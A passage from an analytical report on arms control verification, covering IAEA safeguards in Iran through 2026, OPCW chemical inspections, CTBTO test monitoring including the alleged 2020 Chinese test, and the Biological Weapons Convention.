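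A state with the broader conclusion receives fewer routine inspections. The Agency may, for example, check the state's spent fuel once a year instead of every three months. The Agency reasons that a state would need a hidden plant to turn spent fuel into a weapon, and the Agency now looks for hidden plants as well. This moves some effort away from declared sites, where the chance of detection was already high. A mistaken broader conclusion would therefore weaken the checks on declared material.

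The Agency now plans its work separately for each state, considering how that state could obtain material for a weapon and which routes need the most attention. Russia and some other members worried that this would let the Agency treat states unequally or act on biased intelligence. The Director General replied with a long clarification, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

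### Iran under the 2015 deal

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from December 2003 until February 2006, but never brought it into force. Years of sanctions and negotiation led to the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich.

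The Security Council asked the Agency to monitor these limits for as long as they lasted (resolution reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The deal gave inspectors broader powers than they had anywhere else. They could enter the enrichment plants daily, and instruments on the pipes measured enrichment continuously. Iran also resumed applying the Additional Protocol. If Iran disputed a request to visit an undeclared site, a commission of the parties could settle it within 24 days, and Iran alone could not block the decision.

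Inspectors were also to monitor the production of key centrifuge parts for 20 years and of uranium ore concentrate for 25. This was the deal's best response to the problem Iraq had exposed, because a secret enrichment plant needs both centrifuges and uranium. Iran would have had to hide the supply of each as well as the plant itself. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of the extra work, including the Protocol, at €10.4 million a year, which is cheap by military standards. Voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million of that.

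The Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was within the main limits, but the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Protocol and ended the extra monitoring, and two months later it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Some cameras went on filming, but Iran kept the recordings, and in 2022 it removed 27 of the cameras.

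Iran still allowed ordinary inspections, so the Agency could measure the uranium at declared plants. The Agency could no longer monitor the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges. For 2024 it could therefore still conclude that Iran's declared material remained in peaceful activities, but it had no reliable count of the centrifuges that Iran might install in an undeclared plant.

### What the Agency can account for in Iran

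In May 2025 the Agency completed its assessment of older questions about Iran, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, which concluded that three undeclared sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stressed that the Agency had found clear past violations but no evidence of a current illicit programme. The Agency's board ruled on 12 June that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement.

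Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran suspended cooperation in July. A September agreement on how to resume inspections lasted until November, when Iran cancelled it after another critical vote by the board. Inspectors visited most of the undamaged plants at least once, but the visits stopped after the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

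In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), the Agency reported how much uranium it had lost track of. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on the day of the first attack. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the Agency estimated the rest from information that Iran had provided and from past operating records. At 60 per cent, the total would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

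On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that provided for diluting the enriched uranium in Iran under the Agency's supervision. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, said inspectors would first check whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). President Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July, before any such inspection took place. In September the Agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council.

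The Agency's next report, dated 13 November 2026, showed little improvement. The Iranian news site Tabnak published a condensed Persian text, and The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* and The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quoted from it.

| Subject | Last good information | Position in November 2026 |
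|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg in June 2025 | Amount and location unverified |
| Uranium hexafluoride at lower enrichment | 8,599.6 kg in June 2025 | Amount and location unverified |
| Centrifuges and their parts | Monitoring of the workshops ended in February 2021 | No reliable count |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Iran declared it in June 2025; the Agency had planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the attacks began | Never inspected; exact location unknown |
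| Bushehr nuclear power station | Inspections in September and October 2026 | Fuel stock checked |

The Agency therefore "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, though this does not mean it has found that Iran diverted any. In June, Grossi described a general impression that the highly enriched uranium was still near Isfahan. In October, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged plants. But these judgements rest largely on satellite pictures. The Agency has seen vehicles moving near the Isfahan tunnels that held the uranium, but cannot tell from above what they carried.

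The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) noted that, under the Agency's guidelines, inspectors should verify such material every month. By early December 2026, inspectors had not done so for more than seventeen months. Renewed access might not settle the matter quickly. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran told the Agency as the first strikes began that it had taken "special measures" to protect its material, but put off explaining them. If inspectors now found 400 kg, they would have to determine whether the missing 40 kg was under rubble, had leaked away or had been hidden.

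Iran argues that full inspection is impossible while the United States threatens further attacks. It accuses its attackers of using the Agency's findings as a legal pretext, and military action has followed such findings twice. In November it also objected to an American reward of $20 million for information about its nuclear work, which it said could tempt inspectors to spy. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, an inspection that locates the uranium also reveals where to bomb, so the information may harm Iran more than proof of compliance would help it.

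This fear cannot explain all of Iran's conduct. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol more than four years before the first attack, and in the summer of 2026 it kept inspectors out of the Tehran research reactor, which the 2025 strikes had not damaged. A state secretly preparing its uranium for a weapon would also have reason to cite the threat of bombing, and the Agency cannot tell from outside which motive a state has.

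### Staff, money and outside intelligence

The Agency has over 275 inspectors, who together spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field, according to an IAEA brochure, or about 50 days each. In 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA counted over 1,300 plants and other locations in 2024, so each receives two or three visits a year on average.

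Member states fund the Agency's work, and some pay late. The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of its budget, or roughly $250 million a year, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). That implies a total budget of about $550 million, of which somewhat more than a third goes to safeguards. In June 2026 Grossi warned that the Agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. A government could weaken the inspectorate by withholding its dues, even if it could not stop an inspection by voting against it.

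Inspectors also depend on the consent of the state they visit. Its agreement with the Agency obliges it to admit them, but they cannot enter by force. The state can also reject individual inspectors. In 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the Agency's most experienced enrichment specialists, as its agreement allowed.

The Agency has no spies or spy satellites. It bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, but these are most useful when it already knows where to look, and governments have often supplied that information. In 1992 the Agency's own samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite photographs then showed two places where North Korea might have hidden the waste. The Agency asked for a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

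Tips from a state's enemies can be right or wrong. In 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly accused Iran of keeping nuclear material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Inspectors took samples there the next year and found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. Before the Iraq war of 2003, the United States gave the Agency letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The Agency's staff compared the names, dates and letterheads with genuine records and soon found that the letters were forged. In both cases the Agency used a government's information as a lead and tested it against its own evidence, which was possible only because it had a sample or a document to examine.

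## Supervisory bodies for chemical weapons and nuclear tests

The IAEA can keep accounts of nuclear material because few plants produce plutonium or enriched uranium. Chemical weapons can be made from substances that ordinary factories use for plastics, medicines and pesticides, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, relies mostly on spot checks. A nuclear test leaves only a brief disturbance in the ground, sea or air and perhaps a little radioactive gas, so there is no stock to count. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, instead runs a worldwide network of sensors and leaves governments to decide what the readings mean.

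### Destroying the declared stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans any toxic chemical that a state holds for use as a weapon, including chemicals not yet invented. A state may keep chlorine to treat water, for example, but not to fill bombs. Trapp (2019) argues in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that strict accounting therefore suits only part of the OPCW's work. Ralf Trapp advised the Convention's negotiators and then worked for the OPCW for 13 years.

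Eight states declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, by far the largest of them in Russia and the United States. Inspectors compared the shells, bombs and storage tanks with the declarations, then stayed at the destruction plants while workers burned or neutralised the contents. Until 2003, checks on stockpiles and former weapons factories took up about 85 per cent of the OPCW's inspection effort.

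The Convention set a deadline of 2007, which its members could extend to 2012. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, when workers at a depot in Kentucky destroyed its last sarin rocket. This brought the total destroyed to more than 72,000 tonnes, according to Ouvry's *OPCW missions and resilience*. Inspectors could tell the other members how much was left but could not make either country work faster.

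The total covers only what states declared. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes after joining in 2013, but inspectors later found evidence that its list was incomplete, and chemical attacks in the country continued. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the organisation's head expressed great concern about the growing number of alleged chemical attacks worldwide.

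### Inspecting the chemical industry

The OPCW also visits chemical plants to check that they are not making weapons. The Convention sorts these plants by what they produce.

| Category | Example | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Weapons with almost no peaceful use |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks | One step away from mustard gas |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | A First World War weapon that industry makes in bulk |
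| Other chemical production facilities | Plants making organic chemicals that are on no list | Some could switch to making weapons |

Inspectors originally concentrated on the listed chemicals, but most of their visits are now to the other plants. Those plants accounted for 60 of the 132 industry inspections planned for 2003, and for 130 of the 200 planned for each of 2024 and 2025. The OPCW expected to return to its normal rate of 241 inspections a year in 2026. Pakistan objected in 2003 to moving effort away from more dangerous chemicals. But Iraq had used plants of this kind in its weapons programme in the 1980s, and a state that wanted to cheat would have little reason to use a plant that inspectors visited often.

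There are roughly 4,000 of these other plants, so 130 inspections a year cover about 3 per cent of them. If the OPCW chose at random, a plant that a state was misusing would have about a 28 per cent chance of being inspected within ten years. By the formula given earlier, a 3 per cent chance of detection in a year deters only a state that would lose about 30 times as much from being caught as it would gain from cheating. In practice the OPCW gives more weight to plants that look better suited to weapons work, which raises the chance of detection. But the host gets five days' notice, and inspectors may not recognise a violation.

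During a visit, inspectors tour the plant, question staff and compare the records with the declaration. If they take samples, their analysis equipment can run software that shows only whether listed chemicals are present, which protects the company's other secrets. Samples can also go to outside laboratories, which must pass regular tests set by the OPCW. The OPCW gives the samples new codes and prepares control samples to send with them to check the laboratories' work.

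DESNZ, the British government department that handles these visits, says they are meant to build confidence and deter violations. With so few visits per plant, they are probably better at building confidence. The visits depend on declarations, and at the end of 1999 almost a third of members had not submitted their first one. The OPCW treated most of these lapses as administrative failings and sent staff to help. Trapp thinks this approach was slow but gave governments the skills and commitment to comply.

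### How a challenge inspection would work

The Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, so that inspectors can reach undeclared weapons plants. The host has no right to refuse. The timetable below comes mainly from the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Start | The accusing state names the country, describes the suspected violation and gives its evidence |
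| 12 hours after the request | Last chance for the Executive Council to stop the inspection |
| 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | The OPCW tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | The host accepts the proposed perimeter or suggests another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The host has taken the team to the perimeter |
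| 108 hours after arrival | The host lets the team inside |
| 84 hours after the inspection starts | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |
| 30 days after the inspection | The OPCW submits the final report |

The Council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. At least 31 of its 41 members, a three-quarters majority, must vote to stop it, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members abstain.

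The perimeter determines which buildings the inspectors may ask to enter. A host that objects to the accuser's perimeter can propose a different one, but it must enclose the whole original area. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's perimeter is used. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits, search departing vehicles, subject to managed access, and take air and soil samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

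Once inside, the inspectors negotiate access to each building. The host may cover equipment, log off computers, limit sample tests to listed chemicals or let inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings of their choice. If it closes a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the room is unrelated to the suspected violation. The accusing state may propose an observer, who can advise the team but does not belong to it. The final report describes what the inspectors found and how well the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether the host broke the Convention and whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection.

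These rules give a guilty host time to remove evidence. It may learn the location two days before the inspectors reach the gates, and nobody has to record what leaves during the first of those days. At an undeclared site, the inspectors might not get inside for five days. They are never allowed to search people or private cars on the way out. A host could remove a few drums of nerve agent in that time, but dismantling a production line or cleaning every trace from the drains and soil would be much harder.

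### Why nobody has used it

There is no public record of a challenge inspection in the Convention's 29 years, up to December 2026. Gade (2013), a former OPCW chief inspector, considers challenge inspection the Convention's most significant provision. The threat of inspection may deter violations, but that cannot explain why governments that suspected violations never asked for an inspection. In 2003 the United States publicly accused Iran of breaking the Convention but did not demand one. Syria's government used chemical weapons after it had joined the Convention, so the threat did not deter it.

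Governments may fear retaliation, since a state that demands access to a rival's military base can expect a similar demand in return. Managed access protects secrets only imperfectly, so this would worry the United States more than a small country with few secrets. But large countries are also the most likely to have the intelligence to justify a request.

An accuser also risks an inspection that finds nothing. The host could then present the result as proof of innocence, even if it had moved the evidence. The accuser would already have shared some of its intelligence, and the Council could make it pay part of the cost if it judged the request abusive.

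Members also have less confrontational options. The Convention urges them to consult first, and they can ask the Council to obtain an explanation. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited OPCW experts to take samples on its own territory, so it did not need Russia's consent. In Syria, the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission with the government's agreement. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded a challenge inspection instead of bombing suspected chemical weapons sites in April 2018.

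The fear of finding nothing and the existence of alternatives seem the most convincing explanations, because they apply even where suspicion was strong. Fear of losing the vote is less convincing, since a request needs so little support to go ahead. The long disuse has probably become an obstacle too, because a first request after 29 years would look like a grave accusation even if the requesting state only wanted to settle a doubt.

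### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its monitoring network will have 337 facilities, of which 307 were certified and operating in February 2026, according to the CTBTO (2026). The network uses four kinds of sensor.

| Sensor | Planned number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 stations | Vibrations from underground explosions and earthquakes |
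| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Underwater sound, which can cross a whole ocean |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Pressure waves in the air, too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases in the air |

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations can locate an explosion within hours, but only radioactive material can prove that it was nuclear. Sound travels so well in the deep ocean that 11 hydroacoustic stations are enough to cover the world. The network achieved full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time in 2026, after the repair described in the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

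Under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, host countries own and operate the monitoring stations, and a data centre in Vienna collects and analyses the readings. Every party can see all the data, raw and processed, so a small country's own seismologists can check a superpower's claim. The treaty's organisation reports what happened and where, but the parties decide whether it was a violation and may also use their own satellites and sensors.

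Host ownership is a weakness because a government can cut off the data. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, the US State Department reported in 2020 that China had been blocking the organisation's access to data from its seismic sensors.

The network can identify explosions as small as the equivalent of about 500 tonnes of TNT, about one-thirtieth the power of the Hiroshima bomb. North Korea, the only country known to have tested nuclear weapons this century, has carried out six tests, which served as real trials of the network.

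| North Korean test | Seismic magnitude | Rough yield, tonnes of TNT | Radioactive gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | Under 1,000 | Xenon in Canada about two weeks later |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | A few thousand | None |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | About 10,000 | Xenon in Japan 55 days later |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | About 10,000 | Nothing conclusive |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 15,000 to 25,000 | Nothing conclusive |
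| September 2017 | 6.1 | 100,000 to 250,000 | Nothing conclusive |

The seismic stations detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, when much of the network was unfinished. Radioactive gas was a far less dependable sign of a test, because it has to leak out of the rock and drift past a station before it decays. This mattered little in North Korea's case because it announced its tests, but without gas evidence it would be harder to contradict a government that denied testing.

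### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said that China had tried to conceal its testing by decoupling, which means muffling an explosion in an underground cavity. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. China denied the accusation and said that the United States wanted a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

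The same day, Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, responded that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported.

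Floyd then confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart and, by the coordinates he gave, about 60 kilometres from each other. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so nobody could tell from the data what had caused them. His two statements are consistent, because a sensor can record a tremor too weak to identify.

Independent experts could not settle the matter either. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which produces strong compression waves, while an earthquake usually produces more shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found that the signal's mix of waves resembled an explosion's. But the signal was weak and only one station recorded it well, and a natural earthquake can look the same under those conditions, so NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.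 Satellite images were also inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

Activity at a test site is weak evidence of a violation, because the treaty allows experiments that do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States conducts such experiments in tunnels at its former test site in Nevada.

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) lists three possibilities: China hid a test below the network's detection threshold, the data centre missed one, or there was no test. Kitov searched the records by cross-correlation, which compares the shape of a faint signal with the shapes of signals from other events. Near a known test site, comparing signals with those from past explosions might reveal a new explosion of only a few tonnes, according to a 2020 report that Liang cites.

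Setting off a nuclear explosion in an underground cavity, known as decoupling, muffles it and makes it harder to detect. Liang cites an American scientific review from 2012, which found that a cavity in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-tonne test would then look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. The record for a cavity in salt is 70 times smaller, but China's tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock. The review also warned that a tester could not be sure how much muffling to expect.

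The same review concluded that even explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety checks and simple low-yield weapons, and that larger ones, up to 1,000 tonnes, could help improve more advanced designs. By Nitze's standard, a single small test might not be a militarily significant violation, but a long series could be.

The United States has since tried to improve its detection of muffled tests. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that it set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to imitate one. The experiment also released radioactive tracers so that scientists could study how gas might escape. Better detection may help with future allegations, but it cannot provide more readings from June 2020.

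### Why inspectors could not go and look

The test-ban treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle doubts like these, but they cannot start until the treaty enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Ratifications by 179 other countries, including Tonga in 2026, cannot substitute for the missing nine. The sensors already work because their hosts have agreed to run them in the meantime. No country is yet bound to admit the inspectors, and the council that would send them does not exist.

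If the treaty were in force, a government could request an inspection based on the network's data, its own technical monitoring or both. The suspected country would have 72 hours to explain. The 51-member Executive Council would have to decide within 96 hours of the request, and approval would need at least 30 votes. Inspectors would arrive within six days of the request and could stay for 60 days, or up to 130 if the Council agreed. They could look for disturbed ground and radioactive gas, but would need further approval from a majority of the Council to drill for samples.

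Speed is necessary because the best evidence disappears. Inspectors would look for gases such as xenon-133, which loses half its radioactivity about every five days, and argon-37, which takes about 35 days. The American accusation came more than five years after the alleged test, when both would have been gone. An inspection in 2026 would have depended mostly on finding the right place to drill, but the seismic data gave only a rough location.

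### Automatic and requested inspections

The OPCW's plant visits and the CTBTO's sensors don't require anyone to make an accusation, and both have continued while relations between the major powers were poor. But they can check only what negotiators specified in advance or what the instruments can detect. An undeclared factory or a muffled explosion calls for an inspection on request, the kind governments are most reluctant to start. There has been the same reluctance to use the IAEA's special inspections.

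Voting rules can affect whether a request for an inspection succeeds. Suppose a third of council members support an inspection, a third oppose it and a third abstain. A chemical weapons inspection would go ahead, because opponents need 31 votes to stop it and would have far fewer. A nuclear test inspection would not, because supporters need 30 votes and would have only 17. Abstaining is the safest choice for a government that wants to offend neither side, but it helps the accuser under the chemical weapons rule and the suspect under the test-ban rule.

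Yet the chemical weapons rule has not produced a single challenge inspection, so making inspections easy to approve is not enough. The Vienna Document's area inspections suggest another approach. They happen every year, so requesting one is not a serious accusation. A treaty with a supervisory body could likewise let each party choose a few undeclared sites a year for the body to visit, without giving a reason. Hosts would have to open more sites whose only secrets were unrelated to the treaty, so they would probably insist on strict managed access in return.

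## Treaties with no inspectors

Several arms control treaties ban weapons without setting up a body of inspectors. Their members rely on one another's reports, their own intelligence and, for some weapons, campaign groups. The Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a party to one such treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. The ban on blinding lasers, which also has no inspectors, has largely held.

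### A ban defined by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its 189 members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they have. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains the Convention's "general purpose criterion", under which anything relevant to the Convention is illegal unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Because the Convention uses this criterion instead of a list of forbidden germs, it covers even germs that nobody has discovered yet.

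An inspector cannot tell what a fermenter is for just by looking at it. A vaccine maker may grow a dangerous bacterium in bulk and then kill or weaken it. A weapons plant can grow the same bacterium in the same equipment and then dry it into a powder that people will inhale. Until that last stage, the two can look alike. A defence laboratory that tests masks or vaccines against anthrax also has a good reason to keep live anthrax.

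Quantities of germs are less informative than quantities of plutonium, because germs multiply. A state could destroy its whole stock before a visit and regrow it from a single vial within weeks. The IAEA's method of accounting for nuclear material would fail for germs, since a laboratory can legitimately end the year with far more bacteria than it started with or received.

### Consultation, complaint and annual reports

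A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations, including a meeting of all members. Cuba did so in 1997, when it accused the United States of spraying a crop pest over the island, and Russia did so in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The members did not agree on a finding at either meeting.

A member can also ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, so a complaint against one of them is unlikely to lead to one. Russia was the first to use this procedure, in October 2022, again over the laboratories in Ukraine. Russia and China voted for the proposed inquiry, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

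The third tool is an annual report. Members agreed in 1986 to exchange information on their research laboratories, defence programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease, and later added vaccine factories and past weapons work. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), the most reports submitted in one year is 113, from about 60 per cent of members. CBW Events (2025) dates that record to 2024 and finds that the number has risen for most of the past decade.

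Nobody checks the reports. The support unit's four staff collect and circulate them, and a government can fill in each form by choosing "nothing to declare", as *BWC confidence building measures* describes. The reports still have some value as a baseline. If another government's intelligence agency finds a high-security laboratory that a state left out, that government can ask the state about the specific omission.

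### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the Convention's three sponsors. Around the time it signed, its leaders were setting up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug company. Over the next fifteen years the Soviet programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the next year, and the Soviet government blamed infected meat. American experts disagreed for more than a decade about whether to believe this explanation. A complaint to the Security Council would have met a Soviet veto, and the annual reports the Soviet Union began filing in 1987 omitted its weapons programme.

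Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme when he defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and their experts visited several Soviet laboratories in January 1991. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. An American team that visited Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993 found that most of the anthrax victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day, which ruled out contaminated meat as the source. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits to one another's sites, but these ended in the mid-1990s in a dispute over access to military laboratories.

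The Convention's own tools contributed almost nothing. Inspectors might not have done much better, since IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha in the same years without finding Iraq's secret work there. But Biopreparat was far larger, and regular visits would at least have forced it to hide or explain its production lines.

### Three attempts at repair

In 1991 the Convention's members asked government experts to study how they might verify compliance with it. The group, known as VEREX, examined 21 measures. Some, such as reading scientific journals and studying satellite pictures, needed no visit. Others would have put inspectors inside laboratories to interview staff, take samples or stay permanently. The experts reported in September 1993 that some measures would strengthen the Convention, especially in combination. The BWC Special Conference (1994) considered the report a good basis for further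 work but noted that it left technical questions open, including which germs to cover and in what quantities.

Negotiators began work on a binding protocol in 1995. In a text from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), square brackets mark disputed wording, including the deadline for a state's first declaration, the phrase "to the future Organization" and the word "verification". In March 2001 the chairman circulated a 210-page compromise that would have created an organisation to make regular visits to declared laboratories and investigate suspicious ones.

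The United States rejected the draft and the whole approach behind it that July. It argued that the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect, but would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. This was another case of the trade-off between transparency and security. Critics, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, replied that the decision was hard to reconcile with American warnings about Iraq's biological weapons. The group worked by consensus, so the American refusal was enough to end the talks.

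Members did not return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. By the end of August 2026 the group had agreed on 93.5 per cent of its draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). These agreements are provisional until the members accept the whole text. The group's last session is due to open on 7 December 2026 and has five working days to finish the report before a conference of all members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" without agreement.

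The figure of 93.5 per cent has little bearing on verification, because the report proposes another group to discuss a verification system, not the system itself. Under the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which members have since revised, the new group would consider compulsory declarations, on-site checks, investigations of alleged violations and perhaps a permanent organisation. It would report to the conference after next, which is expected in 2032, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

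Even the new group's agenda was hard to settle. In February 2026 the United States wanted it to look only at the bans on having biological weapons and the duty to destroy them. Other members wanted verification to cover more of the Convention, and some wanted to include the promise to share biological technology. A United Nations transcript from August records a compromise, under which the group would discuss prohibited activities, germs and toxins, and equipment. The United States has also questioned the words "legally-binding", while Russia and Iran have objected to other parts of the report. Each of them can block a decision because the members decide by consensus. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reported that the members' three-day annual meeting in December 2025 closed on its first day after Russian objections to procedure.

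### Could inspectors verify the ban?

People who think the ban cannot be verified start from the problem of purpose. If a weapons laboratory and a peaceful one would look the same to a visitor, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the visit should not change anyone's mind. Worse, a clean report might falsely reassure people. Nitze could accept some hidden missiles because they would be useless without visible tests and bases, but a small hidden stock of a contagious germ could be dangerous on its own.

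Supporters answer that to turn a germ into a weapon, a state must also produce it in bulk, dry it, test it as an aerosol and fit it to something that will spread it, and that each step leaves traces. The experience of UN inspectors in Iraq supports them. The inspectors learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had bought tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq's hospitals could have used only a small fraction of it. Iraq could not explain the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced germs for weapons. But the inspectors took four years to get that admission, even with powers that no undefeated country has accepted.

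Supporters also argue, as VEREX did, that weak checks can provide stronger evidence together. Suppose that each of three checks is three times as likely to give a suspicious result at a weapons plant as at an innocent one. A government that starts with a 5 per cent suspicion would be 14 per cent sure after one suspicious result and 59 per cent sure after three. This calculation holds only if the checks are independent. If all three depend on records that the host wrote, the host could defeat them all with one good forgery.

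On this evidence, inspections would have a fair chance against a large programme like the Soviet or Iraqi one, and a poor chance against a small one that stops short of mass production. Whether inspections are worth the exposure depends on which kind of programme a government fears more. The technical evidence is also old. According to CBW Events, the working group's chairman pointed out that members have not studied the science of verification together since 1993. Officials and analysts have suggested using AI to look for signs of weapons programmes, but Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) find in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* that these ideas are largely untested and in some cases politically contentious.

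### Landmines, cluster munitions and the campaigners who watch them

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines requires each member to report annually on its remaining mines, its mined areas and its progress in destroying the mines. This legal duty evidently does little without enforcement, since only about half the members have reported on time in recent years, a lower share than under the voluntary reporting system for biological weapons.

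A member that doubts another's compliance can send it a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, a meeting of members can vote to send up to nine experts to investigate. In the convention's first 25 years, the members never sent such a mission. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, also relies on reports and requests for clarification, but its text does not provide for such missions.

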